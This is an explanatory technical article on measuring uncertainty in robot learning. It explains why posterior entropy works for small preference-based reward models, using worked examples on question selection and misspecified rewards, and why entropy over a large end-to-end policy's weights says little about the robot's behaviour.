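# Measuring uncertainty in learned robot policies: why posterior entropy suits small reward models and not end-to-end controllers

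## What is posterior entropy, and what does a robot use it for?

Posterior entropy measures how uncertain a learner remains after taking its data into account. A robot that works with people often has to choose between acting on its own and asking a person, and a simple rule is to ask when its posterior entropy is high. This rule suits robots that infer what a person wants as a handful of numerical preferences. However, the dominant approach to robot manipulation now relies on neural networks with hundreds of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, for which posterior entropy is hard to compute and interpret.

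Suppose a robot arm is told to put a block in a hole, but the board has two holes. If the arm can fill either one, it only needs to ask "left or right?" But if it can't reliably insert a block in any hole, the answer won't help, and a person has to take over the controls or teach it the skill. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system that chooses between acting, asking a clarifying question and requesting a physical intervention, which they treat as by far the most burdensome option.

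Asking too often also causes problems. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) described taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo's account doesn't explain how a car decides to request a check, so the episode is evidence that too many requests can worsen congestion, but it isn't evidence about any particular measure of uncertainty.

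### Prior, likelihood, posterior, entropy

A policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations into actions. A reward model scores behaviour by how well it serves what a person wants, and a planner can then search for behaviour with a high score. Michelle Zhao's lecture on human–robot interaction, *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI* (2024), uses the example of a toy robot that has to reach a finish line. The person wants it to pick up a snack, keep away from a puddle and take few steps. The reward model consists of four weights, one each for snacks, distance from the puddle, distance from the finish and number of steps.

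The robot begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights before any data arrive. In Zhao's example there are six candidate sets of weights, each with probability 1/6. The person then compares two routes and picks one. The likelihood is the probability of that choice under each candidate, and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior to give the posterior, the distribution after the data:

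P(θ | choice) = P(choice | θ) · P(θ) / P(choice)

Here θ stands for the weights. Suppose three of the candidates give the person's choice a probability of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.1. After the choice, the probability of each of the first three candidates rises from 1/6 to 0.3, and that of each of the others falls to 1/30.

Entropy turns such a distribution into one number. For an unknown with a finite list of possible values and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is

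H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one value has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n values are equally likely. Six equal candidates give 2.58 bits, and after the person's choice the figure is 2.05. A robot that follows Zhao's scheme keeps asking while the entropy is high, and it can choose its questions by their information gain, the expected fall in posterior entropy from one more answer.

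Real preference weights vary continuously. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) explains that for a continuous unknown, an integral replaces the sum and the result is differential entropy. It lacks some of the convenient properties of the discrete version. If an object is equally likely to be anywhere along half a metre, its position has a probability density of 2 per metre, so the differential entropy is −log₂ 2, or −1 bit. The minus sign has no special meaning, because the value depends on the unit of measurement. In centimetres, the same distribution has an entropy of about 5.6 bits. Changing units does not affect the difference between two entropies of the same unknown, but a fixed threshold such as "ask above two bits" depends on the unit, so an engineer cannot reuse it for a different unknown.

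### Policies without a reward model

An end-to-end policy is one neural network that maps camera images and other inputs directly to robot actions. Engineers usually train it by imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce the actions in expert demonstrations. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that imitation learning helps when a reward function is hard to write down, as it is for passing a needle through tissue.

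The large versions include vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a spoken or written instruction and output actions. SmolVLA, a small VLA, has 550 million parameters. In the experiments in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026), it receives two camera images, an instruction and the robot's physical state, and returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. Each chunk contains 50 actions of seven numbers each. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) uses policies with up to 6 billion parameters. No parameter in these models represents a person's preference, such as a liking for snacks or a dislike of puddles.

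In interactive imitation learning, an expert also supplies actions while the robot is running, so training can continue after deployment. The robot can ask for the right action in its current situation. If the expert gives one, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it acts on its own prediction. The expert's actions are added to the training data, and the policy is retrained on the larger set.

New data matter most under distribution shift, when the situations or expert behaviour a robot meets in use differ from those in training. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learned to wipe a whiteboard from an expert. The expert wiped in straight lines and, in one condition, later switched to a zig-zag. The old demonstrations then no longer showed what the expert wanted, although the board was unchanged. In that condition the robot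 requested about 35 timesteps of expert feedback in total, more than when the expert kept to straight lines.

A posterior still has a definition for such a network. It is a distribution over the network's weights, with more probability on settings that agree with the demonstrations. Every setting θ yields its own distribution over the action a for an observation o. Averaging these over the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution, where D is the training data:

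p(a | o, D) = ∫ p(a | o, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

According to Römer and colleagues, the posterior in this formula is generally intractable for deep networks, so researchers average over a few sampled or separately trained models instead. They tend to measure the entropy of the predicted action, since that is what the robot will carry out.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one prediction

The entropy of the averaged prediction mixes missing knowledge with spread that no further data would remove. A standard identity separates them:

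H[p(a | o, D)] = E_θ[ H[p(a | o, θ)] ] + I(a; θ | o, D)

The left side is the total predictive entropy. On the right, the expected entropy of each model's own prediction measures aleatoric uncertainty, the spread that more data can't remove. This spread can arise, for instance, when there are several valid ways to do a task. The mutual information between prediction and model measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and would shrink with relevant data. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists active learning, in which a learner selects its own training examples, as a standard use of this split.

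Two models that must steer a robot left or right around an obstacle can illustrate posterior entropy. Each model has equal weight in the average.

| Predictions of the two models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain of left, the other certain of right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 50% left, 50% right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One 90% left, the other 90% right | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
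| Both certain of left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that monitored only the total would treat the 50/50 models and the contradictory ones alike, although they call for different responses. If one model is certain of left and the other of right, the demonstrations so far don't determine which way to go, and another would help. If both models predict an even split, the demonstrators probably went both ways. More demonstrations would reproduce the split, and the robot can take either side. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a cup, which can be grasped successfully in many ways, so spread in the actions doesn't necessarily indicate a problem.

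The 0.53 bits in the table also equal the fall in entropy, from 2.58 to 2.05 bits, in the example of the six candidate rewards. They are equal because mutual information is symmetric. On average, we learn as much about the model from an answer as we would learn about the answer from knowing the model. Wimmer and colleagues note that the decomposition was first used in machine learning to pick informative questions, and that researchers later used the same quantity to score the uncertainty of predictions.

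That second role has drawn criticism, much of it from Wimmer and colleagues themselves. Suppose a learner considers every probability of "left" between 0 and 1 equally plausible, a common way to represent complete ignorance. Its total entropy is 1 bit, the same as for the two contradictory models, but its mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. The contradictory models get the higher epistemic score even though they narrow the truth down to two possibilities. One can defend mutual information as a measure of how much better the learner would predict the action if it knew the true probability, but it is a poor fit for the ordinary sense of "how little do I know?".

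The row of zeros in the table matters more for safety. Both models predict left with certainty, but there may be a wall on the left. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes more generally that the decomposition depends only on the predictions, not on what is actually true. Low entropy is therefore a reason to trust a robot only to the extent that there is separate reason to think its models disagree where they are wrong.

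When robot actions are continuous, as they usually are, variance can be used in place of entropy, with the variance of the models' average actions serving as the epistemic part. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) warns that variance misses some disagreements that mutual information detects. Suppose one model always drives straight ahead while another swerves left or right with equal probability. Both average to straight ahead, so the variance of the averages is zero. Yet the two never recommend the same action, and the mutual information is one bit if left, straight and right count as three separate actions.

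### Asking, collecting, warning

Researchers use uncertainty scores in three main ways. A robot can use them to decide when to ask for help, as in the suturing system of Empleo and colleagues, which hands control back to the surgeon when a group of policies indicates a situation outside the training data. An engineer can use them to choose which demonstrations to collect, because expert time is costly. Römer and colleagues score possible starting scenes and request demonstrations from the uncertain ones. A monitor can use them to raise an alarm before the robot fails. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests its own score on both demonstration selection and failure detection.

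These uses depend on different parts of the entropy. New demonstrations reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so a score that rises with harmless variety will waste demonstrations. Asking for help is useful when the helper would do better than the robot. Keller and colleagues test this directly by handing the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy, which stands in for a human. They observe that when chance affects both policies alike, the handover brings no expected gain. If an instruction is ambiguous, such as "put the block in the hole", demonstrators will keep filling different holes. The spread looks aleatoric in a policy trained on their demonstrations, but the robot can remove it by asking the person which hole they mean. Epistemic uncertainty is also not a reliable guide to failure, since a robot may cope well with a scene it has never met and drop a cup it has lifted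 a hundred times.

The uses also differ in how accurate the number must be. To pick five demonstrations from a pool of several hundred, an engineer needs only a ranking, and would still get the same five if every score were ten times too small. Keller and colleagues say that handing over control and acquiring data "may only need a ranking", but add that nothing guarantees the right order. A robot in the middle of a task meets one situation at a time, so it needs a cut-off fixed in advance, usually from earlier runs. A claim such as "this action will succeed with probability 0.9" requires still more accuracy, because it holds only if about nine in ten such actions succeed.

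Readers can miss this difference because "calibration" is used in two senses. In statistics, it means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Römer and colleagues use it for a rank correlation between a policy's average uncertainty on each task and its success rate on that task. A perfect result on their test means that tasks with higher average uncertainty always have lower success rates, but it does not give the probability of success on any task.

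### The problem as Zhao stated it

Zhao, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, published the research statement *Towards Proactive Robot Learners that Ask for Help* in October 2024. She wrote that Bayesian approaches give a robot a measure of uncertainty through posterior entropy, which she had used in her own work. But she added that "an open challenge is how to quantify robot decision uncertainty" when the robot runs on the end-to-end "black box" policies of imitation learning and reinforcement learning (which trains a policy by trial and error on a reward).

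In Zhao's early Bayesian experiments, a robot in a simulated cooking task kept several policies, each suited to one possible reward. It weighted each policy's actions by how likely that policy's reward was, given the partner's behaviour. The entropy of those weights measured how uncertain the robot was about what its partner wanted. Zhao conceded that such methods "were grounded in low-dimensional robot policies". For larger policies, she used conformal prediction, which needs no posterior. It puts sets around any model's predictions so that the sets contain the truth at a chosen rate.

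The gap she described had not closed by 2026. Römer and colleagues and Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues both argue that current large policies come with no measure of their own reliability, and each group proposes one. By July 2026, Zhao had reported in her dissertation, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, that a robot's uncertainty only partly agrees with people's judgements of when it needs an intervention. Even an accurate score may therefore prompt requests when the person sees no need for them.

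Her 2024 statement combines two difficulties that can occur separately. One is computing a posterior over the weights of a very large network. The other is working out what the entropy of that posterior would mean if it could be computed. In the cooking task, the unknown was a person's wishes, but in a network trained by imitation it is a set of weights, about which the person has no wishes.

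## Why does posterior entropy work for a reward model with few parameters?

Posterior entropy works for a small reward model because each unknown, such as the weight on avoiding a puddle, has a plain meaning and a known effect on the person's choices. If an engineer can state that effect, a modest number of answers can narrow down the weights.

The approach goes back to 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out how to infer a probability distribution over rewards from an expert's behaviour. They argued that behaviour rarely singles out one reward. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which its next move leads at random to one of three states. It may value any of the three, so a single best guess would hide the uncertainty. Their likelihood for an expert who takes action a in state s is

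P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

Q* is the total future reward the expert can collect after taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. At α = 0, every action is equally likely, so the expert's behaviour carries no information about the reward.

Ramachandran and Amir gave every state its own reward value and tested problems with 10 to 1,000 states, so some of their reward models had many parameters. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. They checked the posterior itself only on small problems. In one with 16 states, the sampled rewards lay close to the true distribution.

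### Learning from comparisons

Later work on robots had fewer unknowns and used a different kind of data. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a simulated car learn from a person's preferences between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They point out that people find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a many-jointed arm, or to give a trajectory a numerical score, but easier to pick the better of two trajectories.

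The usual reward model in this work is a weighted sum of a few features:

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + θ_dΦ_d(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) lists its features and θ contains the person's weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses four features in its driving simulation: how close the car keeps to the centre of a lane, how close its speed is to a set value, how well it lines up with the road, and how near it comes to another car. The reward depends on only these four numbers, however complicated the drive is.

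The model of the person is "noisily rational". They usually pick the trajectory with the higher reward but sometimes make mistakes, mostly when the two are close. The probability of choosing a trajectory is proportional to exp(reward), so for two trajectories A and B

P(A | θ) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

The person's choice depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories. If the difference is zero, they pick A half the time; if A is ahead by 2.2, they pick it nine times in ten. Multiplying all the weights by ten would leave the best trajectory unchanged, but the person would almost never pick the worse of the two. Researchers therefore limit the overall size of the weights. Bıyık and colleagues, for example, drew weight vectors of length one in their simulations.

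After n questions Q₁, …, Qₙ with answers q₁, …, qₙ, the posterior is

P(θ | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(q₁ | Q₁, θ) · … · P(qₙ | Qₙ, θ)

This formula assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the current question. The symbol ∝ omits a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing this constant requires integrating over all possible weights, but a sampling program can avoid that. The program starts from some set of weights and repeatedly proposes a nearby one. It always moves if the proposal has a higher posterior probability. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposal's posterior probability divided by that of the current weights, and the constant cancels in this ratio. After many steps, the program has visited each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

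Ramachandran and Amir had to reduce the computation this procedure takes, because finding Q* for each proposed reward means solving a planning problem. Their program keeps the best policy for the current reward and replans only when a proposed reward makes some other action better. With comparisons, the program can score a proposed θ without planning, because it needs only the features of the trajectories that the person has already seen. The distribution that Sadigh and colleagues used is also log-concave, so it has no separate peaks that a sampler could miss.

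### Three candidate rewards

For example, a kitchen robot that has to carry a cup of coffee might consider three candidate rewards, one for speed, one for clearance from the edge of the table, and one for smoothness. Each has a prior probability of 1/3, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The robot shows a person a fast route A and a smooth route B that are equally far from the edge. The probability that the person picks A is 0.9 under the speed reward, 0.5 under the clearance reward and 0.1 under the smoothness reward.

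If the person picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.30, 0.167 and 0.033. Dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The entropy is now 1.23 bits. Answer B would reverse the three probabilities and give the same entropy. The question's information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy, is therefore 0.35 bits.

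The symmetry of mutual information offers a second way to reach this figure:

I(θ; q) = H(q) − E_θ[H(q | θ)]

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be when giving it, averaged over the candidate rewards. Before the question, answers A and B are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. The second term is 0.65 bits, the average of 0.47 for a person with the speed reward, 0.47 for smoothness and 1 for clearance. The difference is again 0.35 bits.

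With this form, the robot never has to compute the entropy of the weights, which depends on their units because the weights are continuous. Both terms are instead ordinary entropies, in bits, over a short list of possible answers. The robot can estimate them by averaging answer probabilities over a sample of weights.

Information gain also gives a way to choose which question to ask. Sadigh and colleagues used an older rule, volume removal, which picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the space of candidate weights. In practice, this favours questions whose answers are equally likely on average. The table compares three questions for the robot with the cup. In the third, route A is fast and keeps clear of the edge, while route B is smooth but runs close to it.

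| Question | P(A) under speed, clearance, smoothness | Robot's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical routes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fast or smooth | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Fast and clear, or smooth | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

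The volume-removal score ranks the worthless question tied for first and the most informative one last. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options always attains the best possible score. They argue that the method worked in earlier studies only because its search tended to settle on questions that did not have the best score.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a Fetch robot arm. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of weights and simulated a noisily rational person for each set. They used each rule to choose questions from a pool of 500,000 generated at random. In every task, the estimated weights aligned with the true ones faster when they used information gain.

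The simulated people also made fewer mistakes under information gain, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal. When they could also answer "about equal", the ranges fell to 1.1 to 1.7 and 2.0 to 2.8. However, random questions caused only slightly more mistakes than information gain, so most of this advantage arises because volume removal did worse than random questions.

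Real people may not follow the choice model that the simulated people were built to follow, so the group also ran a user study, with 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions. The researchers did not compare learned behaviours on the Fetch robot because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

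A robot still has to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. This differs from asking while entropy is high. Suppose the robot with the cup could only repeat its first question. After one answer of A, the information gain from asking again would be 0.22 bits. If the penalty is 0.3 bits, the robot should stop, although 1.23 bits of entropy remain.

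It is hard to decide how many bits of information are worth a minute of someone's time. Bıyık and colleagues chose their value by finding where learning levelled off with 100 simulated people, then tested it on another 100. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that covers a whole sequence of tasks. To minimise the person's total effort, the planner chooses between asking about a preference, asking to learn a skill and asking for help.

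The 2019 paper stated that choosing the most informative question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of questions, but *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) says that information gain has no such guarantee. The earlier proof relied on diminishing returns from a fixed set of questions. When the robot adapts its questions to the answers, the proof needs a stronger property, which information gain lacks. The experimental results don't depend on the proof.

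The 2021 article also combines comparisons with demonstrations, which supply the prior. In experiments with simulated people and volume removal, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the robot the weights as well as 30 comparisons alone did in driving, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 in the reaching task. In a study with 15 real users, participants preferred the combined method to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations. Some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question, so even a posterior over a few weights can be slow to use.

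### A policy for each hypothesis

A robot can learn about its partner in a shared task without asking questions. *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) covers this in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two players make and serve onion soup. The researchers first grouped recordings of human pairs in five kitchen layouts by strategy, meaning how each pair ordered and divided the tasks. For example, some pairs give each player fixed jobs, while others do whatever needs doing next.

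For each strategy, they inferred reward weights on six features, such as putting an onion in an empty pot and serving a soup. They then trained a separate policy on each reward. During a game, the robot mixes these policies, giving more weight to those that best predict its partner's moves, especially recent moves.

In an online study, 125 participants performed the task with this adaptive robot and with one trained with a single model of an average partner. Teams with the adaptive robot performed better in two of the five kitchens and collaborated more fluently in three. The study didn't test whether the entropy of the weights was a good signal for requesting help.

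That entropy also calls for caution because the researchers don't obtain the weights from Bayes' rule, though they call them a belief. For each policy, the robot adds up its prediction errors, divides by the total for all policies, subtracts the result from one and rescales. Suppose one of three policies predicts the partner's every move perfectly and the other two do equally badly. The weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and their entropy is 1.5 bits, barely below the initial 1.585. The entropy stays at 1.5 bits however long this continues, whereas that of a Bayesian posterior would approach zero. The weights can still pick out the right policy, but if the robot asks for help whenever entropy exceeds a threshold designed for a posterior, it will keep asking indefinitely.

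A person may care about who does what as well as how the soup gets made. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, represent these preferences as constraints on each partner's contribution and propose a way for the robot to learn the human's constraints. Pilot users worked fluently with the method, though Zhao and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. The constraints are another small set of unknowns with a clear meaning, but the study is only weak evidence that learning them helps.

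### What the small model makes possible

Posterior entropy is useful for a small reward model partly because the model has few unknowns. Each answer to a two-way comparison provides at most one bit of information (Bıyık et al., 2021). If a reward has four weights and each can take one of ten values, there are 10,000 possibilities, or 13.3 bits, so a robot needs at least 14 comparisons to identify the right one with certainty. A thousand such weights would require more than 3,300 comparisons. These are minimums, because real answers contain mistakes and usually provide much less than one bit.

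To keep the model small, someone has to know in advance which features to use. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues explain that a reward that is linear in predefined features is highly structured, while a less structured one needs an enormous amount of data. They propose Gaussian process regression, which places a probability distribution over whole functions instead of over a fixed list of weights. A reward that takes camera images as input needs learned features as well.

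Having few weights helps only if the weights have separate effects. Suppose an engineer included both the length of a route in metres and its length in steps. If the two always rise and fall together, only their combined weight affects the reward. The posterior could then stay wide however many questions the person answered, and the remaining entropy would be about how the weight is divided between the two features, which makes no difference to behaviour. Well-chosen features avoid this problem. For example, the weight on speed relative to smoothness affects which routes the person prefers, so their answers can reveal it.

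The likelihood gives the probability of each answer for any given set of weights. Because the engineer specifies it, the robot can calculate before asking a question how each possible answer would change its estimate of the weights. It can also distinguish a question the person will find hard from one whose answer it can't predict only because it is unsure of the weights. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the accuracy of this model of human choice.

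Finally, a planner can compute a policy for each hypothesis about the weights, so uncertainty about the weights translates into uncertainty about actions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot that has to act without learning more should follow the best policy for the posterior's mean reward. This is because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. Even with a wide posterior, the robot has a well-defined best action and can work out whether an answer would change it.

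### High entropy that doesn't affect the decision

The last point also implies a weakness in posterior entropy, which counts every difference between rewards, including those that don't affect what the robot should do now.

Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a person prefers speed or smoothness, or whether they want it to stay well away from the stove. If all four combinations are equally likely, the posterior entropy is 2 bits. But if none of today's routes go near the stove, the best route depends only on the first preference, so the robot has only 1 bit of uncertainty about which route to take. A question that settles the stove preference has an information gain of 1 bit but doesn't help the robot choose a route today. If the same route were both the fastest and the smoothest, the robot would have nothing to ask, even though the entropy would still be 2 bits.

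Information gain about the reward is then the wrong target. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes that the robot still keep a posterior over rewards, but ask only questions whose answers would help it choose between policies that might be best. In the example, it would ask about speed and smoothness but not about the stove.

How much this improves on ordinary information gain depends on what the robot will do next. The stove preference is useless to a robot with one fixed task, but it would be valuable to a household robot that might cook tomorrow. Ramachandran and Amir made a related argument for learning rewards, that a robot can compute a new policy from a known reward when its environment changes. If engineers know the range of future tasks, they can count a question as relevant when it affects any of them. If they don't, entropy over the whole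 reward is a reasonable fallback, though the robot will ask some unnecessary questions.

Even uncertainty about the best action can overstate the need for help. Two routes may each have a 50% chance of being better but differ so little that the person wouldn't care which one the robot took. Entropy doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the probabilities, while the expected loss from choosing wrongly also depends on how much worse the wrong choice would be.

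### Low entropy around the wrong reward

A more serious problem arises when none of the candidate rewards is right. Bayes' rule still divides a total probability of one among them, so the posterior can concentrate on the least bad candidate and look just like a posterior concentrated on the correct reward.

Suppose the robot with the cup considers only the speed and smoothness rewards, at 50% each, but the person wants it to be quiet, and noise is not among its features. In ten comparisons between a faster and a smoother route, the person always picks the quieter one, which happens to be the faster route six times and the smoother route four times. Each choice of the faster route multiplies the odds in favour of speed by nine, and each choice of the smoother route divides them by nine, so the odds end at 81 to 1. The entropy has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.1, so a robot that relied only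 on entropy would stop asking.

We can detect the mistake from the answers. Someone who cared about speed would pick the faster route about nine times in ten, and would pick it six times or fewer in only 1.3% of series of ten choices. The speed reward fits the answers much better than the smoothness reward does, but it still fits them poorly.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) builds on this distinction. It argues that methods which track uncertainty fail in such cases because they compare hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct. It proposes estimating how well any of the robot's hypotheses can explain the person's input, which it calls "situational confidence", and using that estimate when deciding how to learn from the input. The paper demonstrates the method on a robot arm with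 seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. Low confidence can indicate that the robot's posterior is unreliable, but someone still has to find the missing feature.

More data can even make a learner perform worse if its reward model lacks a relevant feature. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), each of 500 simulated people gave a robot one demonstration and then ten preferences. A Bayesian learner with all three relevant features did at least as well as the paper's own method, which doesn't need the features in advance. When the learner lacked one of the three, its performance declined as more preferences arrived, because it treated every answer as evidence about the other two. A designer would expect further questions to help in this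 setting, so falling entropy would be misleading.

Errors in the likelihood can have a similar effect. In the reaching task of the 2021 article by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot learned less well with three demonstrations than with one, although either was better than none. Good demonstrations are hard to give in that task, and several poor ones concentrated the prior further from the true weights. The features were correct, but the likelihood gave the demonstrations too much weight.

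A reward model can also include the right feature in the wrong form. *Context Matters* (2025) gives the example of a robot working near a stove. When the stove is cold, the robot's distance from it hardly matters, whether the person generally prioritises efficiency or safety. A model with one fixed weight for that distance cannot represent this. If the person accepts a route close to the cold stove, the robot may conclude that they don't mind such routes, and then take one when the stove is hot. *Context Matters* proposes to model explicitly how context changes each feature's importance, separately from the person's underlying preferences. This removes one source of error but makes the model larger, so it has more to learn before its entropy can be trusted.

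## Why does entropy over a policy's weights say little about its behaviour?

Many of a large policy's weights can change together without changing what the robot does, so entropy over the weights includes uncertainty that doesn't affect its behaviour. This would be true even if an engineer could compute the posterior exactly.

### Every direction counts equally

Suppose the posterior over k weights is a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely each weight varies and how the weights vary together. Its entropy is

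H = ½ log det(2πeΣ)

A Gaussian varies independently along k perpendicular directions in the space of weights. If its variances along them are v₁, …, v_k, the formula becomes

H = ½ log(2πe v₁) + … + ½ log(2πe v_k)

Each direction in weight space adds an amount to the entropy that depends only on the variance in that direction, regardless of how the robot's actions change when the weights move that way. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

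For example, take a robot arm whose speed y depends on its distance x from a cup:

y = (a + b)x

The prior treats a and b as independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The robot then learns from 50 demonstrations at x = 1, in which the speeds have a variance of 1. These reduce the variance of a + b from 2 to about 0.02. But a − b keeps its prior variance, because no demonstration at any distance could reveal it. If we rescale this redundant direction to have a variance of 1, its entropy is ½ ln(2πe), or 1.42 nats, both before and after the demonstrations.

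A policy with a million such directions keeps 1.42 million nats of entropy however much data it receives. Halving the variance of a direction that does affect the robot's actions lowers the total by only ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. An error of one part in a million in the total would be four times as large.

Weight entropy also changes only when the posterior does. Between updates, it is the same in a familiar kitchen as in a strange one, so a robot can't use it to decide when to ask for help during a task. This matters less for a small reward model, where the uncertainty is about the person's preferences, which apply throughout the task.

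### Redundant weights and untested weights

Suppose the arm's speed also depends on the height z of an obstacle in its path:

y = (a + b)x + cz

The prior variance of c is 1. None of the 50 demonstrations had an obstacle, so z was always zero. The table shows the posterior after the demonstrations, with a + b and a − b each rescaled to have a prior variance of 1.

| Direction | Variance | Entropy (nats) | Affects speed without an obstacle? | Affects speed with an obstacle? |
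|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.01 | −0.89 | Yes | Yes |
| a − b | 1 | 1.42 | No | No |
| c | 1 | 1.42 | No | Yes |

The posterior gives a − b and c the same variance and therefore the same entropy. But a − b never affects what the robot does, while c affects it as soon as the robot meets an obstacle. Under distribution shift, an engineer needs to tell the two apart and can't do so from weight entropy.

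In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) separate the weight directions that change a network's outputs on its training data from those that don't. They show that, in a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, all the spread along the directions that don't change these outputs comes from the prior. Their test uses the training inputs, so it would put a − b and c in the same group. Telling them apart requires checking the predictions in a scene with an obstacle.

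### Different weights, same behaviour

The sum a + b is a simple case of redundancy. Neural networks have others, which also affect the entropy. Roy and colleagues give the example of a tiny network

f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying w₂ by ten and dividing w₁ by ten leaves every output the same. Roy and colleagues criticise approximate posteriors for giving different densities to weights that produce the same function. However, an exact posterior does this too under the usual prior, in which each weight is an independent Gaussian centred on zero. With prior variances of 1, the setting w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 has a density about 2 × 10²¹ times that of w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 10, although both fit any data equally well.

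Rescaling can also change the total entropy. Suppose a hidden unit has three incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Multiplying the incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing one by ten, in every weight setting the posterior covers, would leave all predictions the same but raise the entropy by 3 ln 10 − ln 10, or 4.6 nats. Learning enough to cut the variance in a useful direction by a factor of 10,000 would lower the entropy by the same amount.

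The order of hidden units is also arbitrary. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) illustrates this with a posterior estimated from 10,000 trained networks, each with two hidden units. The main peak appears twice because swapping the units gives the same function. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders. If the corresponding peaks don't overlap, they add about 5,900 nats to the entropy without adding any uncertainty about behaviour.

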